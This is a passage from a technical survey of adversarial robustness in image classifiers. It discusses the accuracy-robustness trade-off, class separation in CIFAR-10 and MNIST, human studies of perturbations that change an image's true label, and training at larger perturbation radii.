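For p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

The theorem covers every classifier, and more training data would not help, since the argument uses the full distribution. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that real networks lose accuracy for a similar reason, because ordinary training combines many weak cues that an attacker can reverse and adversarial training discards them. They found some support for this in a linear classifier for the MNIST digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training put weight on pixels only weakly correlated with the digit, and adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier.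 Adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

### Clean errors and boundary errors

Zhang and colleagues start from an identity. An input is a robust error either because the classifier mislabels the clean input, or because it labels the clean input correctly but changes its answer somewhere in the epsilon-ball. In the second case the input lies within ε of the classifier's decision boundary, so they call the share of such inputs the boundary error:

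robust error = clean error + boundary error

This holds for every classifier and does not imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero. To show that the terms can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier has no clean error, but every input lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible.

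Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

minimise the average, over (x, y), of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the class probabilities the network outputs. The first term is small when the network labels the clean image correctly, and the second is small when its output stays the same across the ball. The second term compares the perturbed prediction with the clean prediction, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues compares the perturbed prediction with the label. The weight 1/λ balances the two terms. In the strips example, a weight near zero gives the Bayes classifier and a very large weight gives the constant answer.

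Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, so the last column gives upper bounds.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, but raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, increasing the weight over the same range lowers clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

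They read these figures as confirmation of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but the figures show one only for this method and this network. A larger network that they trained with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, both higher than in either of the last two rows.

### How far apart the classes are

If the classes in real data were as close together as the strips, no network could avoid the conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* therefore measures class separation in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed digits from house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes, grouped into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird"). The separation is the smallest l-infinity distance between any two training images of different classes.

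As in the two-point example, robust accuracy must start to fall when the radius reaches half the separation, and clean accuracy can fall once the radius reaches the full separation.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Class separation | Closest balls meet at | A data point enters another's ball at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.369 (94/255) | 0.737 (188/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.212 (54/255) |
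| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 0.094 (24/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 (1.3/255) | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.180 (46/255) |

On CIFAR-10, the two closest balls from different classes would meet only at more than three times the usual radius, and robustness could conflict with clean accuracy only at almost seven times. The margin is smallest on SVHN, where the closest balls would meet at one and a half times the usual radius. On MNIST, the closest balls are still separate at a radius of 0.3, but they overlap at 0.4, the largest radius in the literature described above. Test images are no closer to the other classes than training images are. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220 on CIFAR-10 and 0.110 on SVHN.

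The separation figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images. The paper removes three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples because one picture appears twice, labelled once as "1" and once as "5", and another has a plainly wrong label and a close neighbour. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more are very noisy. With the duplicates included, the separation would be zero, and no classifier could label both copies correctly at any radius.

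Leaving them out seems fair, because a minimum distance exaggerates their importance. A duplicate with two labels forces only one clean error, about 0.001% of the SVHN training set. The paper points out that the limits of Bhagoji and colleagues, which count close pairs, also show no forced errors at typical radii.

### A classifier that is both accurate and robust

If the data are r-separated, meaning that inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, then some classifier is both accurate and robust to moves smaller than r. One such classifier measures the distance from a point to the nearest possible input of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. A clean picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from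 every other class, and the classifier still answers "cat". With CIFAR-10's measured separation, a move of 8/255 leaves a picture at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

Building this classifier requires knowing every input that could occur in each class. If it is built from the training images alone, it becomes the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which is perfect on those images but has no guarantee for new ones.

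Neural networks can also achieve high clean and robust accuracy together on a given set of images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* demonstrates this by training networks of standard design on the test images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, such a network has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 99.99%, and on SVHN the figures are 100% and 99.90%. Scores on training images do not predict performance on new images, but these do show that the networks are flexible enough to achieve both, provided the attack used to measure robustness did not miss many adversarial examples.

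### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

Adversarial training largely succeeds on the training images, but most of what it achieves there does not generalize to the test images. In the same paper, an adversarially trained network labels 99.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of the clean test images. Its robust accuracy is about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. With ordinary training, clean accuracy drops by only six points, from 100% on the training images to 93.8% on the test images.

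The paper tests whether dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, narrows this gap. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with a weight of 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% at the same radius. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.4%, still more than seven points below ordinary training. These figures come from single training runs and a PGD attack of only ten steps, so small differences mean little.

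Too little data is one possible cause of the gap. Schmidt and colleagues described a linear classification problem in which robustness takes more samples than clean accuracy does. Raghunathan and colleagues later constructed a synthetic regression problem in which adversarial training overfits badly if the sample is small, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reproduces the effect. Raghunathan and colleagues later proposed adding unlabelled images to the training data, which TRADES could also use because its second term needs no label.

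But more data does not always narrow the loss in clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on sets of increasing size. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the sets grew, this advantage shrank and turned into a loss. Their theory predicts such a pattern, though the pattern could also arise if adversarial training needs far more images than these datasets contain.

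Nakkiran proposed that the classifiers are too simple. As Morris and colleagues report, he found a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some γ > 0. As clean error goes to zero, robust error must approach 100%, but only because the classifier has to be linear.

Four points in the plane show how this can happen. Class A has the points (0,0) and (1,10), and class B has (0,1) and (1,11). The closest points of different classes are 1 apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct at any l2 distance less than 0.5 from each point. Any straight line that separates the classes must be steep, and it passes within 0.05 of at least one point. At a radius of 0.4, a linear classifier therefore cannot have both 100% clean accuracy and 100% adversarial accuracy, but the nearest-neighbour classifier does.

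The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds for all classifiers, so more flexibility would not help in their example, although Morris and colleagues describe it too as a limit on linear classifiers. A lack of flexibility does not look like the main problem on CIFAR-10 either, because networks have fitted the test images almost perfectly. It is harder to find a robust rule that also works for images outside the training set.

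### Separated samples from touching classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges a weak point in the case against a forced trade-off. The distances between all the images that could occur cannot be inferred from the distances between the images in a dataset. The two can differ enormously when inputs have thousands of dimensions.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples that can be applied to images the size of those in CIFAR-10. Each of an image's 3,072 pixel values is drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the first example, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. In the second, it depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. The Bayes classifier makes no clean errors in either example.

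With a radius of 8/255, an attacker in the first-pixel problem succeeds only if that pixel lies within 0.031 of 0.5, so the Bayes classifier has a robust accuracy of 93.7%. In the average-brightness problem, the attacker can shift the average by 0.031, while its standard deviation across pictures is only 0.005. The attacker can therefore push almost every picture across the boundary, and the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is close to zero. A constant answer would have a robust accuracy of 50%, so the usual radius forces a trade-off in this problem.

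The separation measured in a sample does not reveal this. Two random pictures are close under the l-infinity norm only if all 3,072 of their values nearly agree. In both problems, the closest two pictures with different labels in a sample of 50,000 are almost certainly more than 0.9 apart, over four times the separation of CIFAR-10. A classifier can therefore have 100% clean and robust accuracy on these 50,000 pictures, but none can on new pictures in the average-brightness problem.

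Data drawn from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 3,072 weak features and 60,000 inputs, the closest two inputs from different classes are almost certainly more than 3.5 apart, while the radius is 0.108.

The generalisation gap is ambiguous for the same reason. In the average-brightness problem, a flexible network could fit the balls around its training pictures and then fail on new pictures, as networks do on CIFAR-10. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that even if the true classes come close together, the close images are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high scores there should still be possible. But the random pictures in the average-brightness problem contain no close pairs either, and almost every new one is vulnerable.

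For random images, clean and adversarial accuracy conflict however the images are divided into ten classes of equal size. Ding and colleagues show this with a theorem about how quickly a set grows inside a high-dimensional cube when it expands in every direction. The points outside any one class fill 90% of the cube, and expanding that region by an l2 distance of 0.5 makes it fill at least 99.4%. At most 0.6% of the cube, or 6% of the class, is then more than 0.5 away from every other class. An attack on a perfectly accurate classifier therefore succeeds on at least 94% of inputs at this radius, which is the l2 radius RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

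Real images are not random pixels, and Ding and colleagues concede that their theorem does not explain what happens on real data. Their example at the opposite extreme is MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. People can still read the digits, and any two different images are exactly 1 apart, so a classifier that begins by rounding its input can undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5. On this version of MNIST, they trained a network with a clean accuracy of 97.65% and a certified robust error of at most 3.00%. The same method gave a bound of 37.70% on the original digits. The robustness that training can achieve thus depends on how the pixel values are distributed, even when the classification task hardly changes.

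Natural images probably lie between these extremes. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images within one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions, so theorems about pictures that fill the whole cube do not apply to them. But even in 20 dimensions, a sample can miss an overlap between classes. If two overlapping classes filled a 20-dimensional region, the smallest distance between them in a sample of N images would shrink roughly as N^(−1/10). Bringing CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 down to 16/255, where balls of radius 8/255 meet, would take about 200,000 times as many images.

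A limit based on Bayes error, like Zhang and Sun's, has the same problem, because for photographs it also depends on a finite sample. The pictures labelled both "cat" and "dog" in Restricted ImageNet are direct evidence of some Bayes error, but there are only three of them among more than 250,000 training images.

### Better scores at the same radius

Progress at a fixed radius shows how much of the loss was due to training. In 2019, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD. Salvatore and colleagues include a 2023 RobustBench network with 71.07% at the same radius under AutoAttack, a more demanding test. The definition and the test images were the same, so at least 14 points of the earlier shortfall must have had another cause. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports in its literature review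 that larger networks generally have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, too.

Salvatore and colleagues, writing in March 2026, attribute the remaining vulnerability to the regions of image space that networks assign to each class. For a class such as "cat", they consider every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 90% of being a cat. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the "cat" probability until it passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their two measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

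participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension. A region that extends in nearly every direction also passes close to almost any image, so an attacker needs only a small step to enter it. In their simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072.

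They tested this account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250, and most samples from them looked like noise to a person. In the few classes with the lowest ratios, some samples resembled a horse, a dog or a deer.

The correlation is suggestive, but part of it may come from the method. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny step from the starting noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, so they automatically have a high participation ratio. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how close the region is to random images, which is what the dimension is supposed to explain. The fixed 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose typical confidence on correctly classified test images is only 60% to 70%.

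If the account is right, much of the vulnerability at 8/255 comes from how networks behave in parts of image space that contain no natural images, where their predictions don't affect clean accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues do not test whether a network could shrink these regions without losing clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may still plateau below 100%. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study of large networks trained on synthetic images that puts the plateau near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

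## Can a perturbation inside the ball change what the image shows?

The class separations above are distances between pictures in a dataset. An epsilon-ball also contains pictures outside the dataset, and the definition of robust accuracy gives all of them the label of the centre, which can be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 from MNIST that turns into a 5 when 20 of its pixels change. If the 5 lies inside the ball around the 3, a classifier is robust at the 3 only if it labels both images "3".

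A picture that exposes this mistake is an invariance adversarial example. For a classifier f that labels x correctly, it is a point x* with three properties:

- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε
- f(x*) = f(x)
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is one of the listed classes

The last property rules out pictures in which people see none of the classes. The definition also needs the limit on distance. Without it, if only the final label matters, every ordinary 8 that the model mistakes for a 3 would count as an invariance adversarial example for every 3. Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced the idea, set no limit, but they were studying a network's internal layers.

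An invariance adversarial example changes an image's true label but not the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Robust accuracy counts the unchanged answer as correct.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

Let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest perturbation that moves x into another listed class. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius works well, whether it is below or above this value. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned. In one of their examples, covering a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple is an l2 perturbation of length 19, but random noise of the same length is invisible.

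For this photograph, ε*(x) is therefore at most 19. Invisible noise of length 15 may still change the prediction of a model that is robust at a radius of 10. To be robustly correct at a radius of 20, a model must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

The argument is stronger when the radius is above ε*(x), where an error is certain. At smaller radii, robustness doesn't prevent errors outside the ball, but a classifier that matched human judgement everywhere would make none. The argument therefore shows that no radius makes robust accuracy a guarantee of correct answers, but it doesn't prove that every classifier must fail.

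Using a single radius for all images makes the problem worse, because ε*(x) varies from image to image. Covering a small bird takes a smaller l2 perturbation than covering one that fills the frame, so the same radius can be too large for one image and needlessly small for another.

### Why a better distance is hard to find

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with human judgement to replace the pixel norm is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

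With an aligned distance, we could store one correctly labelled picture from each class and give any new picture the label of the closest stored one. Alignment means that a new picture of a cat is closer to the stored cat than to any stored picture of another class, so it would be labelled "cat". Ten stored pictures would be enough to classify CIFAR-10 without error.

Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, though it would have no other use.

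Alignment is a very demanding condition, however. It requires a black kitten on a lawn to be closer to a Persian cat on a sofa than to a black puppy on the same lawn. A benchmark only requires that no ball contain a picture whose true label differs from that of the picture at its center. Pixel norms meet this much weaker condition if the radius is small enough. The lemma doesn't establish which radii are small enough, and only people can determine that by looking at the pictures.

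### Forty people and a few hundred digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested on MNIST whether a perturbation inside the ball can change which digit an image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* had already described a human study of digits altered in this way in 2019.

For each of 100 random test digits, their program searched the training digits of other classes for a close match. It could rotate a candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels in the 28-pixel-wide image, slant it and resize it. For the l-infinity norm, they also chose target classes that tend to give convincing results, such as 7 or 4 when the test digit was a 1. The program then changed the value of each pixel in the test digit by at most ε, towards its value in the matching digit.

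With a radius of 0.3, strokes that should disappear still have a darkness of 0.7, and strokes that should appear reach only 0.3. With a radius of 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the old and new strokes look much more alike.

They also used the l0 norm, which counts the changed pixels and lets each change by any amount. For this norm, the program split the difference between the two digits into clusters and tried to keep only those that mattered. The successful cases had about 25 changed pixels. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

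Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, and half of the digits were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a label other than the original.

| Digits | Radius | Share whose human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
| l0, automated | about 25 pixels | 55% |
| l-infinity, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| l-infinity, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
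| l-infinity, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| l-infinity, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The 40 people gave about 2,000 labels to altered digits, or around half a dozen per digit, so the result for any one digit is uncertain. But all the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two, so ordinary carelessness cannot explain the changed labels.

The automated rates are also lower bounds, because a better search might find a convincing alteration where this one failed. At 0.4, the researcher working by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the program. At 0.3, the usual radius for MNIST, even the researcher changed only about a quarter of the digits, so most of the balls may still contain no perturbation that changes the digit.

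### What robust models do with these digits

Tramèr and colleagues next compared the predictions of several published models with the new human labels, using only automated digits that people had relabelled. The models include two related defences, ABS and Binary-ABS. The robust accuracies in the table use the original labels.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
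|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |

All four models agree with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The zeros are nearly inevitable because a model with 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 keeps its original answer throughout most balls of that size, so it will misclassify almost any digit in them whose class has changed. The undefended network does better but still gets two thirds of the digits at 0.3 wrong. Its agreement is higher at 0.4 because larger changes are more likely to alter its answer. ABS is barely robust under this norm but agrees with people far less than the undefended network does, so agreement doesn't simply fall as robustness rises.

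The most striking result comes from a network with a certificate, a proof that it keeps the correct label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of the test digits. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that radius, including the failed alterations, it gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The label had changed on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so the network disagreed with people almost exactly as often as the label had changed. The proof is correct, but when an alteration changes a digit's label, the original label that the proof guarantees is wrong.

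In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in their own network. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people on the hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. When they trained on both kinds of adversarial example at once, robust accuracy was 79.0% and agreement was 71.0%. They measured robust accuracy on only 100 digits.

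Their results also depended heavily on the oracle. The algorithm's labels were unreliable, so they had ten people relabel 500 generated digits. Further training on the algorithm's labels reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 99.9% to 7.9%, while training on the human labels reduced it only to 95.0%.

### Why clean accuracy does not reveal the problem

A model can be robust over such a large ball, wrong about part of it, and still accurate on test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial problem, simplified here to two features. One feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The other is +1 or −1, and among all inputs it matches the label only 50.5% of the time. In a collected dataset that leaves out unusual inputs, the second feature matches the label about 95% of the time.

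A classifier that uses only the second feature has a clean accuracy of 95% on this dataset. An attacker has to move that feature by at least 1 to change the classifier's answer, so robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is also 95%. But moving the first feature by just over 0.5 changes the true label. At a radius of 0.99, an attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong about every input it had labelled correctly, without changing its answers.

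They suggest that the number of dark pixels plays a similar role in MNIST. It is presumably weak evidence of whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8, but in the dataset it predicts that class fairly well, and a perturbation of 0.4 cannot change the number.

This kind of error does not lower clean accuracy as long as the test set contains no pictures like the altered ones. MNIST may never contain such pictures, no matter how many digits its makers add, because they centre and straighten every digit.

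### CIFAR-10 at the usual radius

MNIST radii are unusually large, so we can infer little from the digits about photographs at 8/255. The first evidence for CIFAR-10 also came from radii larger than 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues, who reliably misled people with perturbations of 25/255, and Tsipras and colleagues, whose images blend one class into another at 32/255.

The best evidence at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024). The team trained a network on up to 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter a record at the time. AutoAttack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and marked each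 label as low or high confidence. The three people later labelled the unattacked versions.

A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This rule was meant to stop lucky guesses from making a picture valid. Under it, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not, so the attack had made about 7% of the whole test set invalid.

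In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid pictures were too unclear for people to recognise the original class.

The CIFAR-10 horse that looks like a dog is not an invariance adversarial example, because the network's answer changed along with the human one. Robust accuracy counted the network's new answer as an error because it still used the original label. On MNIST it made the opposite mistake, counting models as correct when their answers stayed the same despite a change that people could see.

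Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the complete attacked test set. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and add the average number of correct human answers on the other 2,629. People labeled about 64% of those correctly, which the paper reports as 25% lower than on the unattacked versions. If this means percentage points, people misread roughly one in nine of these pictures before any attack, so about three of the nearly ten points that people lose would have nothing to do with the perturbation. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the ones that fool a strong network are probably among the harder ones.

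The same work arrives at a similar ceiling without any human raters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For a network with N parameters and D training pictures of perfect quality, it is:

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

As N and D grow without limit, only the loss of 0.48 remains. A straight line fitted to their results converts this loss into a predicted plateau of 89.8% robust accuracy. The match with 90.46% is suggestive but may be partly luck, since a second formula they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%. They also estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, while their best network took a little over 10^21, so the plateau is far beyond anything they measured.

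### Removing the spoiled pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid pictures out of the benchmark. With 9,273 pictures remaining, their network's 7,371 successes give it a score of 79.49%, up from 73.71%. The estimated score for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The panel had only three researchers, and they knew the pictures had been attacked. A larger panel of outsiders might count more or fewer pictures as invalid, but an error of a few hundred would not change the main finding. If only half of the 727 were really invalid, the network's score would still rise by almost three points.

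Attacking only one network is a more serious limitation. AutoAttack searches for pictures that this network misclassifies, so an attack on another network would find different pictures, and some of those would be invalid where this network's pictures of the same images are valid. The list of 727 therefore depends partly on which model was attacked. Nobody can remove the invalid pictures from CIFAR-10 once and for all, because the pictures that need checking are created only when someone attacks a model.

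The correction also can only raise the score. The raters never saw attacked versions of the 7,371 pictures on which the network kept the original label. Some of their balls may contain a picture that people would assign to another class, as on MNIST, and the network would then be wrong about it. Where AutoAttack found an invalid picture, the same ball may also contain a valid one that fools the network. The correction, which leaves out such test pictures, counts neither error. The 79.49% is therefore a fairer score than 73.71% for the mistakes that the raters examined, but it is not the share of pictures for which the network would give the same label as people throughout the ball.

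Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a similar effect on CIFAR-100. Attacks at 8/255 made his model classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list mostly agreed with the model. Fort designed the defence under attack and selected these two pictures, so they are more an illustration than a replication. He mainly warns about a bug in another group's attack that had let perturbations grow to as much as 160/255. Pictures altered that much would not show what perturbations within the usual radius can do.

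### Redirecting human judgement in larger photographs

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) studied full-size photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. They ran PGD against a network they had adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 3, and allowed perturbations up to an l2 length of 30. The study had 119 online participants, and each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second.

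With perturbations of length 30, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and neither did blending in a random photograph of the target class. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short exposure does not seem to explain the changed answers.

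Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because random noise of the same length doesn't disturb people and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, but they are large by benchmark standards. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, a length of 30 is an average change of about 20/255 per value. The usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 under the l-infinity norm allows an l2 length of only about 6, so the experiment doesn't show that the benchmark is unsafe at that radius. It shows that a perturbation's effect depends heavily on its direction, which a norm doesn't measure, and that tests with random noise therefore can't establish that a ball is safe.

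It also suggests that invalid pictures become more common as models improve, because attacks on robust networks find changes that are meaningful to people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give a reason not to replace the human raters with a robust network. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks involved agreed with people about half the time, but when two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, their average agreement with anyone is exactly 50%. The better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This shows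 that robust networks and people still draw the boundaries between classes in different places, although the pictures are not small perturbations of other images.

### What class separation leaves open

When the radius reaches half the class separation, the balls around the two closest pictures from different classes touch. The point they share can have the true label of at most one centre, so at least one ball contains a picture whose true label differs from its centre's. A radius that is safe for every picture must therefore be less than half the class separation. Smaller radii can also be unsafe, because the true label can change much closer to a data point, in directions where the dataset has no pictures.

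Human studies show that a perturbation inside the ball can change what the image shows, even when the radius is too small for balls of different classes to meet. On MNIST, the closest balls of different classes meet at a radius of 0.369, but people relabelled 21 of 100 digits at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the closest balls meet at 27/255, but raters found hundreds of invalid pictures at 8/255.

The nearest-class classifier can therefore be wrong inside the balls, even though it scores perfectly on separated data. Every point within 8/255 of a photograph of a horse is much closer to that photograph than to any photograph of a dog in the dataset, so the classifier labels it "horse" even where people see a dog.

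## What happens when a model is trained at a larger radius?

Training at a larger radius makes a network give each training image's label to more of the surrounding images, including more that people would label differently. In practice, clean accuracy drops sharply. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained small networks (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16/255. They used TRADES, AWP, and the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) adds a step to TRADES that briefly shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss and trains the shifted network. This helps robustness carry over to new images.

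| Method | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% |
| Standard | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% |

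The robust accuracies are measured against GAMA, a 100-step gradient attack. AutoAttack lowers them by at most about half a percentage point at 8/255.

### Trade-off or failed training

Only standard training shows a trade-off here, losing 16 points of clean accuracy and gaining 11 points of robust accuracy at 16/255. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had found a similar trade-off, with clean accuracy falling from 85.14% to 68.86% and robust accuracy at 16/255 rising from 12.33% to 22.73%.

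With TRADES and AWP, the networks trained at 16/255 do worse in every column than those trained at 8/255, even in accuracy at 16/255. Their lower clean accuracy therefore came with no gain in robustness. Better networks exist, since training at 8/255 found them, but training at 16/255 failed to find a good one.

Other runs at 16/255 support this. Addepalli and colleagues also trained a variant of AWP whose attack maximises cross-entropy, whereas TRADES maximises the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions. The variant's clean accuracy was 71.64%, almost the same as AWP's, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 was 25.91%, ten points higher than AWP's. The variant differs from AWP in other settings too, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

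Starting at a smaller radius also helps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) proposed extended adversarial training, which first trains a network at a usual radius and then continues at a larger one. In the version that Addepalli and colleagues describe, the network trains at 8/255 and then for only five epochs (passes through the training data) at 16/255. Combined with AWP, this gave 75.28% clean accuracy, 47.63% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 22.61% at 16/255, all higher than AWP achieved by training at 16/255 throughout.

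The distances between CIFAR-10 images don't force a loss at 16/255 either, since balls around images of different classes don't meet until the radius reaches 27/255. The remaining loss could come from images in the balls that people would label differently, or from poor generalisation. In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) give some evidence of poor generalisation at smaller radii. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested each at 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% in all three cases, but on the test images it fell from 69.8% to 69.1% and then 66.0% as the training radius grew.

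These results are from 2022 and earlier, and the networks were trained on at most the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Synthetic images have since helped raise the best robust accuracy at 8/255 above 70%. The results here don't show how much clean accuracy a training set with such images would preserve at 16/255.

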